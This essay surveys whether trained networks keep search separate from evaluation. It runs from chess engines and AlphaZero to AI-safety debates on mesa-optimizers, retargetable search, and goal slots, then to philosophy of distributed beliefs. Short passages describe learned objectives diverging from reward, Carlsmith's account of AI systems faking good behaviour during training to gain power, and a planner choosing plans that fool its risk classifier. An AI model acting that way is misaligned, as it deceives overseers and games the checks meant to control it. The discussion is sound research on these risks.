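# Can a Neural Network's Search Be Separated from Its Evaluation?

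## What would it mean for a network to keep search and evaluation apart?

Many programs that play games or solve puzzles use both search and evaluation. Search, or planning, compares possible future courses of action before the program chooses one. Evaluation scores a state, an action or a plan as better or worse. In a conventional chess program, engineers write the two as separate pieces of code and can change one without changing the other. A neural network gets its abilities from training, and nobody assigns jobs to its parts. After training, it might have one part that searches and another that evaluates, or the same computation might do both. For some networks, there may be no definite answer to whether the two are separate. If they are, an engineer might be able to change what the network aims for and keep its skill at planning.

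### A program with a replaceable scoring function

The two-part design goes back to Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, and Shannon estimated that a program would have to calculate about $10^{120}$ lines of play to cover every possibility from the opening to the end of the game. His program would therefore look a few moves ahead, stop, and apply a scoring function $f(P)$ to each position $P$ it reached. His example function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, took off half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted Black's total from White's.

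The search assumes that the opponent will answer with whatever reply makes $f$ lowest. If $M_i$ are our possible moves and $M_{ij}$ are the replies to $M_i$, the program plays the move that achieves

$$\max_i \min_j f(M_{ij}M_iP).$$

This is the minimax rule. Take a position with two moves, A and B, two replies to each, and two possible scores for every position that results:

| Our move | Opponent's reply | Material | King safety |
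|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 3 | 0 |
| A | second | 5 | 1 |
| B | first | 1 | 6 |
| B | second | 2 | 9 |

If the program scores positions by material, move A is worth 3, because the opponent will prefer the reply that leaves us 3 to the one that leaves us 5. Move B is worth 1, so the program plays A. If it scores positions by king safety instead, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, so it plays B. The search code is the same in both cases. The program can also combine the two scores, with weight $w$ on material and $1-w$ on safety. Then A is worth $3w$ and B is worth $6-5w$, so the program plays A whenever $w$ is above three quarters.

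However, a new scoring function can change which positions the search visits, even when the search code is unchanged and engineers have kept the two parts as separate as they can. Most chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot affect the choice. Under the material score, a program that has found A to be worth 3 can stop once it finds the reply to B worth 1, because B cannot be worth more than that. Under the safety score, it has to examine all four positions.

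Shannon also described a machine with no search, a "dictionary" with the correct move for every position, and dismissed it because chess has roughly $10^{43}$ positions. For the position above, the dictionary might list "play A", the same move that the search scoring by material chooses. But the dictionary has no material score that an engineer could replace with a king-safety score. An engineer who wanted the more cautious player would have to rewrite the entries one at a time and would need another program to work out the new moves.

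In August 2020, the open-source chess engine Stockfish added a new way to score positions while keeping the same alpha-beta search. Its older scoring function summed hand-designed features, each multiplied by a weight. The new one was a small neural network, NNUE, and users could switch between the two. In the larger of two tests in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 games and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength.

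Even here, search and evaluation are less cleanly separated than in the two-move example. When Stockfish's developers announced version 12, they credited its jump in strength to the new network together with "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". They had trained the network on scores from moderately deep searches, so its evaluations already reflected some of what lookahead used to find. The older scoring function was also paired with a small search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that Stockfish played out any unresolved captures and checks before scoring a position, because a raw score means little in the middle of a queen exchange.

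### Neurons, weights and distributed representations

A neural network has no such border written into it. It consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. In the standard recipe, which Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, sets out, a neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$:

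$$a_i = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j\Big).$$

Training usually adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, which measures the error in the network's output and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it, repeatedly, over many examples. Because all the examples share the same weights, training on one affects the output for others. In Bullinaria's network for pronouncing written words, extra training on "dint" improved the output for "tint", and extra training on "pint" made it worse.

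The sharing extends to activations. In a distributed representation, many neurons together represent each item, and each neuron helps represent many items. Suppose a network stores material $m$ and king safety $s$ in two neurons whose activations are $m+s$ and $m-s$. For the position worth (1, 6), the activations are 7 and −5. Neither neuron represents material or safety alone, but the next layer can recover both, since half the sum is 1 and half the difference is 6. The network stores material along the direction (1, 1) and safety along the direction (1, −1). One or more such directions span a subspace, which need not line up with single neurons.

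Trained chess networks seem to mix things in roughly this way. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chess players to rate how consistently individual neurons in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural chess program, responded to one recognisable thing. The neurons averaged 2.05 on a five-point scale, while features that a separate training procedure had extracted from the same kind of layer averaged 4.15.

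### Policy, reward, value and goal

Four terms from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error, are easy to confuse. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Go program that keeps three of them clearly apart.

A policy is a rule that turns a situation into a choice, or into probabilities over choices. AlphaGo's policy network took a Go position and returned a probability for each legal move. The reward is the number that the training environment gives an agent for what it does, which in AlphaGo's case was zero until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state under a given policy. With $z$ for the final result and $p$ for the policy that both players follow,

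$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both play by } p\,].$$

Reward and value differ on almost every move of a game, because the reward stays at zero while the value rises and falls. Value also depends on who is playing, so a position that a strong player would win may be worth little to a weak one. How well a policy plays alone is a poor guide to what it contributes to a search. AlphaGo's developers had two policy networks, one that imitated human experts and one that self-play had improved. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Inside the tree search, however, the imitator was the better source of candidate moves, while the stronger policy was more useful as the basis for the value function.

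The goal is what an agent's evaluation ultimately favours, and it may differ from the reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for king safety in a training environment where material and safety always rise together. An agent that scores positions by material would earn the same reward as one that scores them by safety. Only a position where material and safety favour different moves, like the one with moves A and B, could show which goal the agent had acquired. Even there, a single choice would reveal little, because "play A" fits every blend that gives material more than three quarters of the weight, and it also fits a memorised table that contains no goal.

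### Search outside the network and search inside it

AlphaZero, built by Silver, Hubert and colleagues to play chess, shogi and Go, uses one network with two outputs. Shared layers (the trunk) feed a policy head, which gives move probabilities, and a value head, which estimates the result. The original AlphaGo used separate networks for policy and value. Ordinary code around the network runs a Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the code follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, preferring moves with a high probability, a good average value and few visits so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it calls the network and passes the value back up the path. After many simulations, it picks a move based on how often it visited each one.

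Here the search seems at first to be outside the network and the evaluation inside. Training complicates this, because it pushes the policy head towards the move probabilities that the finished search produces. With each round of training, the network learns to reproduce some of the search's results, and it becomes a strong player without the tree. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the raw network played its most probable move. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was rated 3,144 with search.

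Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess, with 400 simulations per move for the players that used a tree. The ratings come from one tournament:

| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

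Their own network had 270 million parameters and learned to predict the score that Stockfish would give each move. It was rated 2299 in the tournament and, on a different scale, 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The code around the network gets a score for every legal move and plays the highest, so a comparison one move deep still happens outside the network, and any deeper comparison has to happen inside it.

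Playing strength alone cannot show whether the network searches internally. Memorization is a poor explanation for its strength, since it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. At least two other explanations remain. The network may compare lines of play internally, or it may have learned features of positions that predict Stockfish's score without tracing any line. The strongest engines still run a search outside the network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026.

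Language models allow an arrangement between the two. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model on game data until it could track the board, list legal moves and score them. In external search, a controller program ran the search tree and called the model for moves and scores. For internal search, they trained the model to write out the tree as text in a single call, including scores, up to three moves deep. In one chess position, the model's immediate scores favoured the wrong move, while the written search found the only winning one. The text shows lookahead and scores separately, but the same weights produce both, so we cannot tell from the text whether the underlying computation is also divided.

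### Four senses of a clean split

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that researchers use probing and ablation, among other methods, to study what happens inside a chess network. A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. For the two-neuron layer above, a probe that learned to take half the difference would read off king safety. An intervention is a change made to activations or weights to see what it causes, and ablation is an intervention that deletes something. For instance, Lin and colleagues subtracted one feature at a time from Leela's activations and recorded how much the probability of a given move changed.

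These tools can test different claims, and "search and evaluation are separate" might mean any of four things. The wiring could be separate, with mostly different neurons and connections doing the search and the evaluation. The information could be separate, with scores and candidate lines in different parts of the activations, so that a probe can read one from a place that does not carry the other. The effects of damage could be separate, so that one kind of damage disrupts the search but not the scores, and another does the reverse. Finally, the parts could be replaceable, as they were in Stockfish in 2020, so that an engineer can replace one and the rest still works.

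The damage test comes from the study of brain injury, where psychologists call the pattern a double dissociation. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. One could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47% of irregular words, and the other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Psychologists have often inferred from such pairs that the brain has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a counterexample in an artificial network. Different damage to the network produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words. The network had no separable components, so a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules.

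Bullinaria disputes how much follows from this, and attributes the disagreement with Plaut mostly to terminology. He also describes two ways to get a misleading result. In a very small network, single neurons can act as modules. And two tasks that share a resource may lose performance at different rates, so that the network does better on the first task after light damage and better on the second after heavy damage. Researchers who found a double dissociation between search and evaluation would need to check for both problems before treating it as evidence of two separate parts.

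Parts of a network can also be wired separately without being replaceable. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) built a tree search into a neural network, with one subnetwork to assess new positions, another to choose which branch to follow and a third to pass results back up the tree. The assessing subnetwork outputs a vector, or list of numbers, rather than a single score, and what those numbers mean is determined by training all the subnetworks together. If an engineer swapped in an assessing subnetwork from a different training run, the other subnetworks probably could not use its output.

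The reverse happens in the two-neuron layer. Both neurons carry material, so the wiring is mixed, but an engineer can still replace the material value without changing safety by moving the activations along the direction (1, 1). A network might also hold information about king safety in a few neurons that nothing downstream uses. A probe would read safety from them accurately, but deleting them would not change any move.

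Sternberg (1999) defines modules in a way close to replaceability, as parts of a process that can be modified separately. As evidence, he asks for two factors, one that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. This requires less than a full exchange of parts, and it suits trained networks better because an experimenter can often slightly change a part that nobody knows how to rebuild.

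### Degrees of separation and choices of description

Each of the four can hold to a degree. In the two-neuron layer, for example, the first neuron could carry $m + cs$ and the second $s$ alone, where $c$ measures how much safety leaks into the first neuron. Later layers would then recover material by subtracting $c$ times the second activation from the first. Deleting the second neuron removes the safety reading and changes the material reading from $m$ to $m + cs$. With $c = 0.1$, the material reading for the position worth (1, 6) is 1.6 instead of 1, and a program that scores by material still plays A. With $c = 1$, the reading is 7, and the program switches to B. The error in the reading grows steadily with $c$, but the choice of move changes only when $c$ passes one third. Two reasonable measures of separation, the error in the reading and the change in the move, can therefore give quite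 different results for the same network.

The question of whether two computations are separate is well posed only if its answer does not depend on an arbitrary choice of description. Stating the level of description partly solves this problem. The layer with activations $m+s$ and $m-s$ is mixed when described by neurons and separate when described by directions, and both descriptions are correct. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) likewise point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that, in trained networks, a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron while leaving each in its own subspace.

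Other choices are harder to pin down. Go back to the search that looks at our move and the opponent's reply, and define a new scoring function

$$g(M_iP) = \min_j f(M_{ij}M_iP).$$

A program that looks only one move ahead and scores with $g$ will choose the same moves as the original program in every position. In the example, with material as $f$, $g$ gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The opponent's reply can therefore be described as part of the search or as part of the evaluation. In a hand-written program, we can tell which it is by finding the function that contains the loop over replies. A trained network has no such code. Unless its weights or its responses to interventions favour one description, the boundary between its search and its evaluation is a convention chosen by whoever describes it.

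## Why do some researchers expect a separable planner, and why do others doubt it?

Much of the disagreement about whether networks separate search from evaluation comes from reasoning about training rather than from measurements. Researchers who expect a separable planner argue that training rewards general methods, and that a planner that can serve many goals is more general than one built around a single goal. Those who doubt it argue that special-purpose shortcuts take fewer resources and tend to mix a goal with the means of reaching it. Philosophers had a similar argument about beliefs in the 1980s and 1990s.

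### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for expecting networks to learn search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things.

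The definition depends on the algorithm inside a system, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not meet the definition, because a person did the searching that produced its shape. Shannon's dictionary of chess moves would not meet it either, however good the moves were.

The definition calls for an explicitly represented objective, but it doesn't require that an engineer be able to find and replace that objective. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a subsystem within it. Even if a probe could read the objective, the search might rely on shortcuts that work only for that objective. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Other researchers have since claimed to find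 a mesa-optimizer in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Their main argument is about when the work of choosing good actions takes place. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can do the work in advance by tuning heuristics, or rules of thumb. Alternatively, the network can do it on the spot, when it meets a particular situation. Let $P$ be the number of bits that training can supply, and suppose the environment contains $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Let $f(x)$ be the cost of building a network that can itself supply $x$ bits in any situation. Whatever training does not spend on the searcher goes into tuning, spread over all $N$ situations, so the best choice is

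$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify $f(x)$, the bits of optimization that search adds in each situation when $x$ of the $P$ available bits go into building it. Suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $\sqrt{x}$. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits, and the best mixture, at $x = 25$, raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, while putting everything into search gives each one 100. In this example, search helps more when the environment is more varied.

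They call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. But chess positions have much in common. A rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in millions of them, so the benefits of tuning are spread less thinly than the formula implies.

Some researchers also expect search because training tends to favour simple solutions, and a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. Search is less likely when fixed rules are enough for the task, as in tic-tac-toe, or when a penalty on running time favours heuristics learned in advance. Gradient descent might also never reach a search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and a partial search algorithm may not be an improvement. Recurrent networks, which pass activations from one time step to the next, are better candidates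 for search because they can compute for longer.

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that if an ordinary network ever learned to play chess well, it would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level network is a natural test case, but its strength alone does not show whether it searches internally.

### Search that takes its goal as an input

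John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, calls a process general-purpose search if it accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable because changing its input makes it plan for a different goal. A mesa-optimizer, by contrast, could have one objective built in permanently.

Wentworth expects retargetable search because planners solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with a different destination. A planner with Seattle built in as its destination could not solve these smaller problems. Wentworth argues that if training favours compact solutions and the environment is varied, training should favour one planner that accepts many goals over many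 planners with one goal each.

He pictures this as settling the tightest constraint early, rather than generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries, for example, will probably fix a time first, then pick whichever shop is close to where they will be. Fixing the time rules out most plans without anyone having to consider them.

If a network had such a search, engineers could set its goal directly by finding where the search receives its goal and writing in another. Wentworth proposes this as a solution to inner alignment, the problem of making a network's own objective match the one its developers trained it on. Developers would still have to choose a good goal and find something inside the network that represents it. Experimenters have since tried replacing goals this way in small networks.

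In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, favours small weights, which are not the same thing as a short program. He argued that if trained networks were compact programs with parameters to spare, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short programs may turn out to be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of two is already a lot of redundancy. Vendrov also thought that breaking problems into subproblems would favour reusable search only in recurrent networks, and most language models are transformers, which are not recurrent. The essay still made him more inclined to expect inner search.

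Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition was too broad. The standard formula for fitting a line to data accepts any set of points and returns the best line, so it might count as search under Wentworth's definition even though it never compares two lines. Similarly, a network could be retargeted to new goals without comparing possible courses of action.

### The A* objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that giving a planner a new goal would not be enough. His example was A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two places. A* keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored. For each place $n$ it adds the road distance travelled so far, $d(n)$, to a heuristic estimate of the distance still to go, $h(n)$:

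$$\text{score}(n) = d(n) + h(n).$$

It always explores the place with the lowest score next and stops when that place is the destination. A good heuristic keeps it from exploring useless directions.

Suppose a road runs east from Home through Hill and Lake to East Port, and another runs west from Home through Farm to West Port. All six places lie on a straight line, each 2 km from the next, but the roads wind, so each stretch between neighboring places is 3 km long. The heuristic is the straight-line distance to the destination.

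| Place | Road from Home | Straight line to East Port | Score for East Port | Straight line to West Port | Score for West Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hill | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Lake | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| East Port | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Farm | 3 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| West Port | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 6 |

On the way to East Port, the program explores Home, Hill and Lake, then finds that East Port has the lowest score on its list. It never explores Farm. If we change the destination to West Port but keep the old heuristic, the program explores Home, Hill, Lake, East Port and Farm, in that order, before it reaches West Port. If we change the heuristic as well, it explores only Home and Farm.

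The old heuristic does not produce a wrong route here, because travelling 3 km by road can never bring the program more than 3 km closer to East Port. A* finds the shortest route to every place it explores when its heuristic has this property. But the mismatched heuristic wastes effort, which can make the search fail. A program that could explore only three places would still find East Port, but with the mismatched heuristic it would reach that limit before exploring anything west of Home. A heuristic learned by a network may lack the property that guarantees shortest routes, so it could lead to wrong routes too.

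Shah expected the heuristics in powerful systems to be much more specialised than straight-line distance, and he saw no clear way for engineers to rewrite them for a new goal. He also suspected that comparing plans would be a small part of the job. A system might consider ten plans or a million, but most of the skill could lie in which plans it generated.

This also affects what we can conclude from Stockfish, whose developers replaced its scoring function in 2020 but kept its search. The old and new functions both estimated who was winning. Another participant in the discussion proposed a harder change, which was to make Stockfish try to have as many pawns as possible. Its shortcuts for recognising promising moves would then favour the wrong moves, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

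Wentworth answered that a planner can generate its own heuristics. One method is relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution to guide its search on the full one. In a maze, the planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as an estimate of the path length, wherever the start and exit are. He added that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps someone short of time to settle the time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout.

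In the route map, a program could store the column of distances to East Port, or store each place's position and subtract to calculate distances. If it subtracts, the heuristic changes automatically when the destination changes. Shah's objection applies to a network that has learned something like the column, and Wentworth's answer applies to one that has learned something like the subtraction. There is no obvious reason why training on a single destination would favor the subtraction.

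Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't build in heuristics specific to a system's objective if the system only ever has one. Wentworth replied that he had a different system in mind, one that repeatedly calls the same search on new subproblems and so needs the goal as an input. Engineers would change only the outermost goal and let the system continue to set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a trained program could have this design and that his point about heuristics did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they trained on, and search to play a minor role.

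Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult's planning, even if they could read and edit the whole brain. Wentworth thought retargeting would basically work, although the resulting person would pursue a single target in a way that ordinary people do not.

### The cost of keeping a goal separate

One reason for doubt is that a separate planner takes more computation, as Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive*. In a fully factored agent, a world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks them and a planner picks the best plan, and engineers can swap any of the three. Planning from scratch at every step is slow, so developers often train networks to output actions or values directly. These networks are much faster, but a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Separation also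 requires an agent to learn facts irrelevant to its present goal, such as the existence of West Port when it only ever travels to East Port. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off curve, and that different systems will end up at different points along it.

*Searching for Searching for Search* points out that a neural network can also take only a limited number of steps in a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces an output. Many search algorithms run until they find an answer, so a network can only approximate them with a series of heuristics. The boundary between search and heuristics is not very sharp, though. For example, a thermostat follows a fixed rule, but we could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

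The essay tries to define search in a way that covers random trial and selection, gradient descent and binary search, but calls the resulting definition too broad to be useful for finding search in a network. It suggests looking instead for individual steps, such as generating, scoring, comparing or eliminating options. A scoring step would be strong evidence of search even if nobody could identify the whole algorithm. However, the essay suggests that most forms of search probably involve no consistent objective, so finding the search might reveal little about the goal.

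A network limited to a fixed number of steps can still keep its search separate from its evaluation. Shannon's program, for example, looks a set number of moves ahead and has a separate scoring function. But the limit prevents a network from searching for as long as a hard problem requires. Language models that write out their reasoning can partly get around this because each new piece of text gives them another pass through the network.

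### Clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith discusses both possibilities in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. A system with what he calls clean goal-directedness has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that uses knowledge, reasoning and other abilities to pursue whatever is in the slot. In a system with messy goal-directedness, purposeful behaviour emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, so the system's goals are hard to separate from its abilities.

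Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum, though he says he is not fully clear about it, and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts may fail in cryptocurrency. He expects AI systems around human level to remain somewhat messy, because local heuristics are fast and work well in familiar conditions.

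He gives an example in which goals and skill are hard to separate. Bob, an animal rights advocate, takes a job on a factory farm to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves doing the tasks efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, and Bob honestly tries to do the work well, but Fred will probably do it better because Bob's compassion slows him down and distracts him. If a network were like Bob, changing its goal would also change how well it performed.

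Separability also affects training. If a network stores its goal separately from its planner, gradient descent can make a small change to the goal and immediately redirect the whole planner. Carlsmith argues that in a network without this separation, a new goal might require changes to many heuristics, tastes and habits of attention.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a goal slot. They quote Millidge on the drawbacks of separation and add that networks trained as a whole for one task generally outperform networks assembled from separately trained modules. They argue that an AI learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They call this view goal reductionism, and they call the opposing view, that goals are more fundamental than behaviour,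 goal realism. They also quote Carlsmith, but in that passage he is describing a picture used in some other analyses, and he calls it an open question how far real networks fit it.

They also argue that a goal inside a network might explain little about the network's behavior. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for $N$ operation plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. When $N$ is large, they expect the planner to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. Suppose one plan in a thousand is like that and the classifier always rates it safest. The planner then has about a 1% chance of choosing such a plan from 10 candidates and a 63% chance from 1,000, and it is almost certain to choose one from 10,000.

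This planner's search and evaluation are very cleanly separated, since an engineer could replace the classifier without touching the language model. But "avoid lawsuits" describes its behaviour badly, because its output mostly reflects the language model's habits when $N$ is small and exposes the classifier's mistakes when $N$ is large. The example is therefore evidence against inferring a system's goal from its evaluator, even when the evaluator is separate.

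Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. By that standard, Shannon's dictionary has the same goal as a search program that plays identical moves. But an engineer who wanted to change that goal would still care a great deal whether they had the dictionary or the search program. In a later comment, Belrose called the section on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who rejected the essay's main objection to treating every possible goal as equally likely.

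### A queen that comes out early

The designer of one chess program told the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but the rival program contained no statement of that goal or anything close to it.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen out too early. In one, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to stronger ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring function rewards aggression, because the designer was thinking of the middle game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so the program keeps getting to its queen too soon. The early queen moves come from combining the search's order of consideration with the evaluation's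 reward for aggression, and an engineer could fix the problem by changing either one.

Cummins also considers a program with weak tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights, so it moves its queen early partly because of how its opponents play. In another version, the program contains an instruction to move the queen early but doesn't represent it as something it could reason about. Cummins thinks this program doesn't believe it should move its queen, just as a rubber band has no beliefs about stretching. Even a program that completely separates search from evaluation can therefore have a purpose that we would not find by inspecting its scoring function.

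### Beliefs in a distributed network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks have no part corresponding to a single belief. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items, so a person can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues say their argument extends to desires and other attitudes, so it also applies to goals.

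They trained a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. Network A learned 16 sentences, and training continued until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly, though neither was in its training set. Network B learned the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

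In a conventional database, a programmer could point to the extra entry. The differences between networks A and B were spread across the weights, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match any of them to the seventeenth sentence. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored belief rather than another contributed to a given answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

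Comparing the weights is a weak test, because two networks that start from different random weights can end up with very different weights even after learning identical sentences. The differences between A and B may therefore have little to do with the sentence about fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden but discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though they think critics must show that one is likely. The two-neuron layer that stores material and king safety as $m+s$ and $m-s$ has such an encoding.

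Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in patterns of activation. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the relevant sentence, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. This objection matters less for a planner, because an engineer who wants to redirect its plan needs to find the goal only while the network is planning.

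Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged the argument with a concrete counterexample. As they read it, the argument assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. The two-neuron layer shows how this assumption could be false. A later neuron that adds the two activations receives $2m$, so it responds to material alone, even though both neurons also carry safety. Ramsey answered that no feature of Forster and Saidel's own model was both truly distributed and causally discrete. To apply this dispute to modern networks, we would have to decide whether a direction that runs across many neurons counts as a part.

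Other philosophers denied that beliefs need discrete parts. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argued that a good high-level description can group mechanisms that are physically quite different, and that terms like "belief" may do this even if they pick out no discrete inner state. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan compared the case to physics. Quantum theory does not vindicate our ordinary notion of a table, but it does not follow that there are no tables. If Clark and Egan are right, "it wants to win" could be a good explanation of a network's moves even if the network has no part that an engineer could swap to change what it wants.

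### What each position predicts

These researchers disagree most clearly about what would happen if an experimenter changed whatever represents a network's goal. Few of them describe such an experiment in detail, so the table gives the results their arguments imply.

| Position | Inside the network | After a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, for mesa-optimizers | An explicit objective, most likely after varied training and in recurrent networks | Behaviour follows the new objective, with no promise about efficiency |
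| Wentworth | One search that accepts many goals, including its own subgoals | Planning stays about as good |
| Shah | Heuristics tuned to the training goal, with some search | Planning gets slower or worse until the heuristics change too |
| Carlsmith, for messy systems | Values and skills that share the same machinery | Some skills change along with the goal |
| Belrose and Pope | Heuristics that depend on context | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations may not follow the new objective coherently |
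| Ramsey and colleagues, for widely distributed networks | No separate part for each goal | Any edit disturbs other things that the network has learned |

The strength of the evidence from a retargeting experiment depends on the network tested. Wentworth expects general-purpose search where training is varied and subproblems recur, so failing to retarget an agent that always had one simple goal would be weak evidence against his view. Successfully retargeting an agent trained on many goals would also be weak evidence against Shah's view, because training would already have prepared the agent's heuristics for a new goal.

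An experimenter would also need to measure both success and effort. In the route map, the program with the outdated heuristic reached West Port but explored five places on the way instead of two. A test that counted only arrivals would therefore favour Wentworth, while one that counted the places explored would favour Shah.

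## Do trained networks fall into clusters of strongly connected neurons?

If one group of neurons did a network's search and another did its evaluation, we might expect strong connections within each group and weak ones between them. Researchers can look for such groups using only the weights, without running the network or knowing what any neuron does. They call a network clusterable to the extent that its neurons divide this way. Most measurements come from networks that classify images, so they are better evidence about how ordinary training affects connections than about planning.

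### Measuring how well a network divides

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) first turns the network into a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each neuron is a point, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so weights of 4 and −4 count the same.

A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. For any division of the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, let $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ be the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and let $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ be the sum of the degrees of its neurons. The normalized cut is

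$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

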